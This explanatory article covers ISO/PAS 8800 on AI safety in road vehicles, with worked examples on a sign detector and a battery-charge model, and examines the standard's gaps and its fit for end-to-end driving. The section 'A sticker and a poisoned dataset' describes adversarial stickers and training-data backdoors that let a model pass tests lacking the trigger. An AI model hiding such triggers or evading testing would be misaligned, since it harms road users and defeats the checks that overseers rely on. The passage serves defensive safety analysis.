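# What ISO/PAS 8800 covers and where it stops: AI components, end-to-end driving and language models in vehicles

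## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of AI in a vehicle?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is an international specification for engineers who put artificial intelligence (AI) into production vehicles and have to show that the result is acceptably safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it in 2024. The AI may be, for example, a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image or a more modest model that estimates how much charge a battery has left.

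PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a format ISO uses when a market urgently needs guidance. A working group agrees on the text quickly, and after at most six years ISO converts it into a full International Standard or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 8800 was written by Working Group 14, which sits under ISO's technical committee for road vehicles (TC 22) and its subcommittee for electrical and electronic components (SC 32). Experts from 17 countries took part, according to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the testing and certification company UL Solutions. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and a multi-part successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is in preparation.

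The full text is 172 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs. ISO publishes the abstract, the introduction and the list of clauses for free. The clauses themselves are public only where engineers with a copy have quoted or restated them.

### The two older standards

Carmakers already had two safety standards for electrical and electronic (E/E) systems, meaning a vehicle's electronics and their software. The older one, ISO 26262, covers what the CSA Group, a Canadian standards body, calls "malfunctioning behaviour" in its catalogue, such as a broken wire, a flipped memory cell or a bug in the braking code. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm (exposure), and how easily the people involved can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding.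 Low combinations get the label QM, for quality management, instead of an ASIL.

The second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, the camera may work as designed and the software may run as written, but the system still misses a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if nobody considered low sun, or in the performance, if the detector doesn't handle low sun well enough.

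A function that needs no ASIL under ISO 26262 can still need a risk assessment under ISO 21448. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, work through the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, wrongly locates itself on the motorway, and offers the feature. Under ISO 26262 the event was rated severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2, which is QM, so no ASIL applied. Under ISO 21448 any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a further assessment of the remaining risk, however rare the situation. The engineers conclude that an AI component with a QM label may still need ISO/PAS 8800 applied in full. That seems right, because an ASIL measures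 how much rigour a malfunction deserves, and the car in this example makes its mistake without any malfunction.

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO describes the document as tailoring or extending ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to tune its own performance. That unit falls outside ISO 21448 because the standard concerns functions where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors.

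### Scope and basic terms

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that include one or more electrical or electronic (E/E) systems using AI technology, in series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It addresses the risk of undesired safety-related vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI. An output insufficiency occurs when the AI's output is not good enough for safety although nothing has failed, for example when it misses a pedestrian. A systematic error comes from a mistake in development and recurs under the same conditions. A random hardware error comes from a physical fault, for instance in the chip that runs the neural network.

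UL Solutions gives a simple case of the first source, in which a training dataset contains no examples of a certain animal because nobody specified that it should. The weakness has no effect until such an animal steps onto the road, which engineers call the triggering condition. The model then misses or misclassifies the animal, and the vehicle may hit it.

ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to a piece of AI if engineers can foreseeably assign it a share of a vehicle-level safety requirement, a step called allocation. This holds whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for something else. ISO leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis (identifying what could cause harm and how severe it could be) to other standards.

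"AI element" is the widest term, for any part of the vehicle's systems that uses AI. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definitions of two narrower terms, "AI system" and "AI model". An AI system is any part of the vehicle, or a whole vehicle function, that uses at least one AI model. An AI model is a construct of logical or arithmetical operations that generates an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues prefer this to the broader definition in the EU AI Act, under which almost any complicated rule-based program might count as AI. ISO's definition includes everything that learns from data, as well as older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a knowledge base, but excludes programs that only follow rules fixed in advance.

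Between the system and the model there is one more layer, the AI component. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, set out which standard governs which layer:

| Layer | Meaning | In a stop-sign detector | Governing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A function at vehicle level | The automated driving function | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | The AI part of that function, to which engineers allocate safety requirements | Image preparation, detection and classification together | ISO/PAS 8800 |
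| AI component without a model | Conventional processing before or after the model | Image preparation | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | The construct that makes the inference | The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

An AI system in this vocabulary is therefore much smaller than a self-driving car. It is one part of a larger system, which ISO calls the "encompassing system", and its requirements come from outside the AI system.

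### One requirement, followed through

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document doesn't set an error rate that every model must meet. According to its introduction, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology moves too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The evidence comes from the AI safety lifecycle, a sequence of work that runs from requirements through data, design, testing and safety analysis to monitoring on the road. Engineers are supposed to go through it repeatedly.

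The clearest public illustration is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI). Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, follows a camera-based road-sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle. He covers only insufficiencies and assumes that other work addresses hardware faults.

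It begins outside the AI. Engineers analyse the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the vehicle expects to meet gives the tolerable probability of missing any one of them. Hawkins leaves both numbers open. The next step is to turn a probability per sign into a requirement per image, because the camera sees each sign in many successive frames and the car's decision software can wait for several detections before it acts. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how early the car has to know. Out of this come three requirements on the detector:

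- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must refrain from reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only together with the software around the detector. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate just under 1% would permit a phantom stop sign roughly every three seconds, so later software has to filter out false detections. If each sign appeared in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the 95% figure by seeing nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and never seeing the twentieth. The car would then run one stop sign in twenty. A sound derivation would have to account for the dependence between frames, since a branch that hides a sign in one image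 usually hides it in the next.

Alongside the requirements, the engineers define the input space, meaning everything the AI system may have to process. It includes a description of roads, weather and traffic, which the industry calls the operational design domain, and technical properties such as image size, resolution and data format. A preparation step rejects images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network, and a rejection can trigger a safe state in the surrounding system.

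The engineers then refine the requirements into terms a machine-learning developer can use. Hawkins sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. A second requirement extends that score to rain, fog, glare, darkness, damaged signs and signs up to 50% hidden. Under ISO/PAS 8800, each refined requirement must trace back either to an allocated safety requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of insufficiency, and somebody must justify that meeting the refined set is enough. That is difficult to justify here because one composite score replaces three separate limits, and box overlap in an image doesn't measure distance in metres. Hawkins describes the check needed to support the 0.90 figure but does not carry it out.

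Data comes next, with its own lifecycle and safety analysis. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, with 20% of each class set aside for internal testing. The images come from German roads but the car is meant for British ones, so the team removes the signs that do not apply in the UK. This does not add the British signs that German roads lack. The team also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and reduces the number of over-represented speed limit signs. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones, some made with generative AI, and people check random samples of these.

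The team bases its design on YOLO, a common type of object detector, and starts from a network already used in an autonomous truck, which saves training effort. The team trains many candidates, keeps those that pass both requirements on the internal test data, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. It logs each choice and the reason for it.

People who took no part in development assemble the verification data and include many hard cases, such as fog combined with partly hidden signs in low light. Every test needs a pass or fail criterion. In the haze test, which stands in for fog, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting on an image filter, and somebody still has to relate it to real visibility. If real fog gets thicker than the model can handle, the specification requires this limit to be reported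 back to the vehicle level, where engineers may decide that the car should drive itself only in lighter fog.

Hawkins stops here. In the full lifecycle, the AI system is then integrated into the vehicle system, where validation has to confirm that it still meets the requirements originally allocated to it. Safety analysis accompanies the whole process, using established techniques such as fault trees. When a test fails, the engineers estimate the risk, look for the root cause and change whatever was at fault, which may be the data, the model or the requirement itself. Abbaspour and colleagues sketch this loop for their motorway detector with invented numbers. The target might be at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If testing suggests more, the engineers raise the confidence threshold below which the car hands back control, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again.

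Each stage adds a piece to the assurance argument. Hawkins builds five pieces, from the allocated requirements to the verification results. After the vehicle is sold, developers have to collect field data, re-evaluate the argument periodically and respond to unacceptable risks. A modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to the road.

### A battery gauge

The same method also applies to components that don't sense the road. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a model that estimates an electric car's state of charge, the percentage of energy left in the battery. Drivers see this estimate as the range display, but it is also a safety function. If a charger relies on an estimate that is too low, it can overcharge the battery, which can then overheat, release gas and, in the extreme case, go into thermal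 runaway. The team did not need ISO 21448 because no cameras or radar were involved.

Their design puts a simple conventional monitor, called a safety cage, around the AI. The network produces the estimate, while the monitor reads voltage and temperature and blocks the output when it leaves the safe range. Strict safety requirements can then apply to the monitor, which engineers know how to build and check, and they can design the network for accuracy without having to prove much about its internals. This works only if the monitor catches every dangerous way the network can fail. The network itself must meet safety requirements for any failures the monitor cannot catch, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to those requirements. Skoglund and colleagues include readings that stay stuck at a plausible value among these failures.

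The RISE team tested the effect of stuck input values on an existing recurrent network, a type of model suited to sequences. The network reads 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature before each estimate. Its developers had trained it on six mixed discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell. The RISE team used the 25°C test data, forced a single bit of one input signal to stay at 0 or 1 from the start of the discharge, and compared the estimates with those from clean data. They repeated this for bits 3 to 64 of each 64-bit number, leaving out the first two because errors there might crash the program.

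Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Most of the error came from the few bits that set a number's scale, and the effect dropped steeply in the bits that carry fine detail. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimate went wrong only below about 44% charge, because above that level the bit was already 1. A bit stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature faults disturbed the estimates least. Nobody can tell from the data how the network weights its inputs, so an engineer who ranked the faults by how much they distorted the data would have ranked the hazards wrongly.

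The experiment is small and covers only discharging, although the worst hazard arises in charging. The team also left testing the monitor for later work. That gap matters because the monitor relies on voltage, the signal whose faults affect the network most. If the monitor and the network read the same faulty sensor, they may fail together.

### Why the method was workable

In both cases, somebody had turned a danger to people into a quantity that a test can measure before the AI work began. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI safety lifecycle starts only once system-level safety analyses and requirements exist. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the same assumption more specifically, as a vehicle-level limit on risk that engineers have already broken down into error rates or similar targets for the AI component. This is possible for a stop sign and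 a battery percentage because each has a right answer that people can establish independently, by labelling an image or measuring a cell, so engineers can define "good enough" as a number.

The inputs are also manageable. Three electrical signals are easy to list. The sign detector's inputs are road scenes, which are harder to list, but it has one narrow job, so its designers could name the half-dozen conditions most likely to make it fail and test each one.

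The surrounding system also keeps many of the AI component's errors from causing harm. The car's software tracks a sign over many frames and combines the camera with other sources before it brakes, and the battery has its monitor. Without these safeguards, every wrong output would reach the brakes or the charger directly, and a detector that may miss one frame in twenty would be far from adequate.

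## What does it leave out, and what fills the gaps?

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once engineers have a safety requirement for an AI system. It does not cover how to produce that requirement, or several other tasks that a newcomer might expect in a document on AI safety in vehicles. Some of these tasks have dedicated documents, while others have general guidance at best.

### Hazard analysis

ISO leaves hazard analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 because it regards this as vehicle-level engineering. The division makes sense, since the harm from an AI error depends on what the car does with the output. If a sign detector only puts a symbol on the dashboard, the driver can still see a stop sign that it misses. If the same detector feeds a car that drives itself, the miss can send the car into a junction without braking. The detector's error rate is the same in both cars, so nobody could tell the two hazards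 apart by studying the model alone.

For most functions, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 supply the analysis. For automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task at least under stated conditions, there is also ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). Published in April 2025, it covers Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where nobody has to be ready to take over. David Ward, head of functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, the British engineering company that led the UK delegation, calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of such systems in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*.

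Under ISO/TS 5083, engineers first define the driving feature and the risk they will accept. They then derive safety requirements, design and verify the system, and validate it, for example by calculating collision rates. After launch they monitor the fleet, control changes and deal with crashes. They bring all of this together in a safety case for the whole ADS.

Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 connects this process to AI. ISO describes the annex, which runs to about 17 pages, as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. It is informative, which in ISO's terms means it contains guidance but no requirements. The annex is available only for purchase, but the structure around it shows how the two documents fit together. For a robotaxi's pedestrian detector, the team would set a tolerable collision risk for the vehicle, allocate a share of it to perception, take the detector through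 the AI safety lifecycle, and add the resulting evidence to the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) similarly treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation steps.

ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a breakdown of the vehicle's risk limit, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that this breakdown is missing for Level 3 systems. That criticism dates from March 2025, a month before ISO/TS 5083 came out. ISO/TS 5083 offers a worked example of a numerical risk criterion and a way of classifying incidents against it, but only as an "example solution", so each developer still has to choose a breakdown and defend it. ISO registered work on a new edition of ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, according to the catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*.

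### How much risk is acceptable

Because ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, developers have to take their criterion from elsewhere. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles used with ISO 21448:

- The new system is at least as good overall as what it replaces (known by its French initials, GAMAB).
- Its safety benefits outweigh the new risks it introduces (positive risk balance).
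- The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system adds very little to the death rate people face anyway (minimum endogenous mortality, MEM).

These principles can give different answers. A driving system that halves deaths among car occupants but kills more cyclists may be acceptable if judged by total deaths. Under ALARP, the developer would still have to explain why it left out a cheap fix that would protect cyclists. Testing the model cannot settle which principle to use, so a developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 may still choose a criterion that regulators or the public reject.

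### AI outside the vehicle

Suppose a camera at a junction uses a neural network to spot pedestrians and warns approaching cars. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the camera's interaction with AI elements on board the car, but not the camera's development. The carmaker therefore has to deal with warnings that arrive late, never arrive or are wrong. The camera's developer can follow guidance from its own field or, where none exists, use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference. The same rule applies to outside systems with only an indirect effect, such as AI that monitors a fleet for problems, and would also apply to a language model that a car reaches through the cloud.

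Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a requirement on the vehicle's side of such a link. Their motorway detector must synchronise its map with a central server at least every 24 hours. If it can't, the car must not drive in full autonomous mode until it gets an update or has a stored map with at least 95% overlap. This protects the car from an outdated map but not from an up-to-date map that is wrong, which is the server operator's responsibility.

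The 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, allows an automated driving system to include off-board elements. A remote computer that helps to steer a robotaxi would then be part of the system whose safety the developer must demonstrate, but the development of its AI would fall outside ISO/PAS 8800. The obvious way to close that gap is to use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference, but nothing in its scope requires anyone to do so.

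### AI tools and particular methods

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the tools and frameworks that engineers use to build AI, but it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI themselves. Some tools fall into both categories. The generator behind Hawkins's synthetic rain images, for example, was both a development tool and an AI model. The general clause on tools applies to it, but the standard has no rules for errors specific to generators, such as rain that looks convincing to people but differs from what a wet camera records. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* quotes a functional safety manager who says people are exploring generative AI to simulate scenarios and create test cases. If a generator leaves out the same conditions that the model it tests handles badly, the tests will miss those failures.

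The specification also gives only general principles for established kinds of machine learning, without going into the details of any one method, such as deep neural networks (ISO's own example). One annex does discuss how to identify "software units" in systems based on neural networks, which is difficult because ISO 26262 relies on testing small pieces of code one by one and a network has no obvious pieces. In the 2024 ISO draft, another annex had headings on robust training, transfer learning and maps of the image regions that most influenced an output. Both annexes are informative, meaning they set no requirements. For more detail, ISO refers readers to the general AI committee it runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose reports include ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on the robustness of neural networks. The developer must still justify that the chosen method can meet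 the requirements, which for a new method means relying on research papers and the company's own experiments.

### Is cybersecurity outside the scope?

The abstract and introduction do not explicitly exclude cybersecurity, though many engineers treat it as another exclusion. The evidence for the exclusion is indirect. ISO does not list deliberate attack among the sources of risk in the scope, neither of the two standards that the specification extends is a security standard, and no heading in its table of contents mentions security or attacks.

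The ISO subcommittee that wrote ISO/PAS 8800 also wrote ISO/TS 5083, which includes "cybersecurity considerations" in its scope and has a separate heading for security monitoring. This strengthens the case that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out cybersecurity. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), engineers at HORIBA MIRA and its parent company, also list ISO/PAS 8800 under AI safety and discuss AI security standards separately.

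Automotive IQ takes the opposite view, that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses cybersecurity and emphasises robust measures against cyber threats. The clauses may well advise engineers to coordinate with their security colleagues. But the table of contents lists no section on analysing attacks, so the safest reading is that ISO/PAS 8800 does not set out how to achieve security.

That task belongs mainly to ISO/SAE 21434, a joint standard of ISO and the engineering association SAE International. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces, throughout their life. It sets requirements for processes and prescribes no particular technology. Its core is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers identify what needs protection, work out what harm an attack could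 do and by which route, and rate the harm and the feasibility of the attack. They rate feasibility instead of the failure frequency that safety engineers usually consider, because how often something fails by itself means little when somebody is trying to make it fail. They then use the results to derive cybersecurity goals and, from those, requirements.

Its requirements for checking the result are thin. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes them as "very high-level". ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report in preparation, will give further guidance but set no requirements.

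### A sticker and a poisoned dataset

Two attacks show where the boundary causes problems. In the first, someone puts small stickers on a stop sign. Wooderson and colleagues cite experiments in which such stickers changed how an image-recognition system read a sign, although a person would ignore them. The attack leaves the car's electronics untouched and its software running as written.

In safety terms, this is an output insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it as it would to a dirty or damaged sign. Hawkins included damage and partial obscuration in his robustness requirement, but a test on randomly damaged signs reveals little about a pattern that somebody chose because it fools the model. The sticker also appears in every frame, so tracking software that waits for several detections may get the same wrong answer each time. ISO/SAE 21434 covers finding this threat and rating its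 feasibility. The remedy, perhaps retraining the detector or checking its output against a map, changes the AI system, so ISO/PAS 8800 applies again. The project needs both standards and has to decide who passes what to whom.

The second attack corrupts the training data before the car is built. An attacker adds images that pair a chosen pattern with a false label. The finished model then behaves normally until the pattern appears on the road, a flaw known as a backdoor. Wooderson and colleagues report that researchers have physically demonstrated such attacks against lane detection, and that the attacks worked despite various defences. They also list poisoned data as a threat to battery models, so an electric car's range estimate could be affected too.

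The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 should catch many honest mistakes. A backdoor is harder to catch because the model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. The independent people who assembled Hawkins's verification data would have had no reason to include a trigger they didn't know about. His detector also started from a network trained for a truck, and a backdoor in that network could survive the retraining. Controlling who can change the data and recording where each image came from both help, but these are security measures. It is less clear whether ISO/SAE 21434 applies here than it was for the sticker, because a labelling contractor's server is not a component of a car. General information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 may have to cover it.

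In January 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British Standards Institution, presented a technical guideline that directly addresses this overlap to a United Nations (UN) working party. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), an online catalogue of UN vehicle-regulation documents, lists it as *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*. Both attacks call for the two steps named in the title, deriving security requirements for the AI itself and testing them in practice. Because the guideline comes from a national authority, it does not settle how the two international standards divide the work. Wooderson and colleagues mention two broader standards on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090 and a European one, which were at an early stage in 2025.

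### Three safety standards on one feature

Combining the safety standards is difficult even without an attacker. Abbaspour and colleagues used ISO 21448 to find a hazard in the hands-off motorway feature, then used ISO/PAS 8800 to turn it into requirements on the AI. They expanded one sentence, that the system must use diverse sensing to keep the feature on its permitted roads, into nine requirements. For example, the detector must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the position is off by five metres.

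The paper is a proof of concept. The engineers assumed that the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it, and they built no detector to test the requirements. The requirements also conflict in places. One calls for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the detector gives five results a second, the rate set for its confidence score, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors among the 180,000 results in ten hours. The limit of one error would then make the 99% requirement redundant, unless the engineers count classifications in some other way.

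Another requirement is that the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than three metres in 30 seconds. On a motorway, that could cause the rear-end collision that the safety work is supposed to prevent. A safety measure for the AI would then have created a new hazard at vehicle level, and the engineers would have to take it back to the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards. Engineers who use the three standards together therefore have to repeat the process, and the paper covers only the first pass.

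### Conformity is not approval

A carmaker can follow all these standards and still lack permission to sell the car. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), a study of vehicle cybersecurity, lists ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 as voluntary, with no official supervision or sanctions. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary too. Commercial pressure can still lead companies to follow such standards, since a carmaker may reject a supplier who ignores ISO 26262. But in the European Union and other places that apply UN Regulations 155 and 156, on cybersecurity and software updates, an authority can refuse to approve a vehicle type that doesn't comply with them.

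Binding rules of this kind are now in preparation for automated driving. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A regulation takes effect on its specified date only for countries that have not objected or opted out, under the treaty procedure described in the UN's notification (United Nations, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests (meeting record, GlobalAutoRegs). Evidence gathered under ISO/PAS 8800 could go into that safety case, but the authority would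 judge the case under the regulation.

A separate UN informal group is working on AI in vehicles, but it cannot make law and only prepares proposals for the World Forum. ISO/PAS 8800 was on its agenda in October 2025 and again in June 2026, when the group submitted GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. That draft identifies risks at each stage of an AI system's life and seven that apply throughout, including poor documentation and weak governance. The group then began to restructure the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the September version draws its risk-management practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the two UN regulations on cybersecurity and updates, so it covers safety and security together. The practices are illustrative, and the formal document is due in June 2027.

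The Chinese carmakers Geely (2025) and Dongfeng (August 2026) and the chip-design company Synopsys (2026) have received certificates under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO does not certify companies or products, so each certificate records the judgement of the company that issued it, within a stated scope, and is not an approval. A process certificate shows that an assessor examined how a company organises its AI work, such as its rules for data, testing and changes. The company could follow those rules and still train a poor model. A product certificate covers a specific version of a component or model.

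Synopsys supplies chip designs and engineering software, so its certificate can only cover a component of a driving system or a tool for building one. The two carmakers' ISO/PAS 8800 certificates do not by themselves show that anyone assessed a complete driving model. To show that, a certificate's scope would have to name the model, its version and the conditions it drives in. Even then, the assessor would have needed vehicle-level hazards and risk limits from outside ISO/PAS 8800 to judge whether the model was safe enough.

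## Does it fit a driving system learned end to end?

The road-sign detector and the battery gauge each did one narrow job inside a larger system that other engineers had specified. In an end-to-end driving stack, learned components turn sensor input into a planned path or control command, so the AI does most of the driving. Whether ISO/PAS 8800 suits such a stack depends a good deal on how developers build it, because "end to end" covers several designs.

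### What "end to end" can mean

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a safety-analysis paper led from Jilin University in China, distinguishes two types of end-to-end driving system. In a monolithic stack, a single model replaces the whole chain of perception, planning and control. It turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and the numbers it computes in between have no agreed meaning. In a modular end-to-end stack, developers keep separate modules with explicit interfaces but train them together. When the planned path is bad, training passes the error back through the planner into prediction and perception and adjusts all three. Engineers can still inspect what passes between the modules, such as a list of nearby vehicles with their expected paths.

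Either type can also run beside a conventional system. The chipmaker NVIDIA designed its DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, this way. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end stack does the core driving while a "classical" safety stack runs in parallel. Ali Kani, who runs the company's automotive business, argues that the second stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and keeps the car within safe boundaries when the learned stack meets something rare (Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*). He lists certificates and assessments for ISO 26262, cybersecurity and UN requirements for complex electronics, but none for ISO/PAS 8800.

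### The case that it fits

ISO/PAS 8800 is "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions", according to its introduction. Its definition of an AI system can cover a whole vehicle function. A network that turns camera images into steering commands is therefore within its scope, as long as engineers can assign it a safety requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800 also fits end-to-end driving because it relies on a project-specific assurance argument. A developer could argue from driving tests, a monitor, restrictions on where the car operates and fleet data, without showing that the driving network meets limits written for object detectors. The table of contents has a heading on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so the argument need not consist of error rates alone. An informative annex gives an example of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method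 looks for unsafe control actions, so it is a natural starting point for a network that outputs only control actions.

The guidance on data arguably matters more here than it did for the sign detector, since an end-to-end stack learns nearly all of its behaviour from data. A developer may therefore use ISO/PAS 8800 for end-to-end driving, though it is much less clear that the document provides a method for doing so.

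### Little left to allocate

Hawkins could set a separate numerical requirement for his stop-sign detector because tracking software, a planner and other sensors between the detector and the brakes each handled part of the task. A monolithic network has no output that reports a stop sign, so the requirement on the AI system is almost the same as the requirement on the car, which is to stop at the line. Together with the equivalent requirements for every other situation, this comes close to requiring the AI system to "drive safely".

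Engineers could write several hundred testable rules, such as "stop at the line" or a minimum gap to the car in front, and test a monolithic network against all of them. But they would lose the easy tests of individual components and much of their ability to diagnose failures. Every labelled image can test a sign detector, whereas testing the whole network requires an approach to a junction, on the road or in a simulator. If the network fails to stop, it may have missed the sign, misjudged the distance or imitated human drivers who roll through stop signs. The engineers would need to know which before they could choose the right fix.

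A modular driving stack is also an imperfect standard of comparison. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes with a similar stretch of free road ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other is a street where school has just ended and a bus is waiting, so children may step out from between parked cars. A perception module that marks the free space correctly meets its specification in both, but the safe speeds are very different. A network trained on whole scenes might learn the difference without anyone having specified it, but nobody can check this against a specification.

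Ullrich and colleagues also explain that if the interfaces between modules are fixed and every module meets its specification, engineers can assure each module separately and update one without assuring the whole system again. This approach reaches its limits as the modules come to depend on one another. Suppose a car wants to merge, and its prediction module takes the car's own plan into account. The module predicts that the driver behind will brake to make room, so the plan looks safe because of a prediction that was itself based on the car merging. This can happen even when every value passed between the two modules is within its permitted range. Ullrich and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in monolithic stacks, which lack even these interfaces.

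### Supervised learning and software units

Two parts of ISO/PAS 8800 seem like they might help. The public preview includes only their headings, so the discussion below covers what guidance of that kind can do.

Clause 9.5 concerns requirements for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. Its headings include managing uncertainty, refining the input space, restricting output insufficiencies and designing metrics and thresholds. A driving model that imitates recorded human driving is formally supervised, with the human's path as the right answer. Average distance from that path is a poor safety metric, because many other paths are also safe. A model that leaves half a metre more room than the human did when passing a parked van gets the same error as one that leaves half a metre less, although the first may be safer and the second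 may hit the van. Engineers would need other metrics, such as clearance or time to collision. Some developers train driving models by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward in place of right answers. The title of clause 9.5 does not cover that method, though the general workflow in clause 9.4 presumably does.

Annex F briefly covers software units in neural networks. In a modular end-to-end stack, the modules are the obvious candidates for these units. Engineers can give the planner a correct list of vehicles, check the path it plans, then remove one vehicle from the list and check again. Joint training makes the results harder to interpret, because the planner may have adapted to the perception module's usual errors. If that module tends to overestimate distances, the planner may have learned to brake early, and it could drive worse with perfect inputs than with the usual flawed ones.

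The only parts of a monolithic network that engineers could test separately are layers or groups of layers. They can catch programming errors by checking that a layer's code does its arithmetic correctly. But nobody can specify what the thirtieth layer should output for a particular street, so no test of that layer will reveal that the network never learned to give way to cyclists.

### BMW's objection

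The most developed criticism comes from people who have taken an automated driving system through approval. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors describe the method behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on component error rates, and that there is no standard way to derive these at Level 3.

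Their explanation starts with cars that a driver supervises. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter that needs no complex perception can prevent steering movements too violent for any driver to correct. The driver can handle gentler errors, so engineers can set an acceptable rate for those, perhaps one per 1,000 hours, and demonstrate it in field tests. Without a supervising driver, safety depends heavily on the perception system, which will always miss something. ISO 26262 is built around correcting every error that engineers find, which is impossible for a sensor with unavoidable variation. At Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 calls for breaking down the vehicle's risk into component performance, but it is vague about how.

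BMW's alternative supplies that step. Engineers identify undesired vehicle behaviour in specific hazard scenarios and design a redundant system whose uncertainties they can name. They collect data on each uncertainty and run many randomised simulations to estimate the remaining risk. A sensitivity analysis then shows which uncertainties matter most, and they repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

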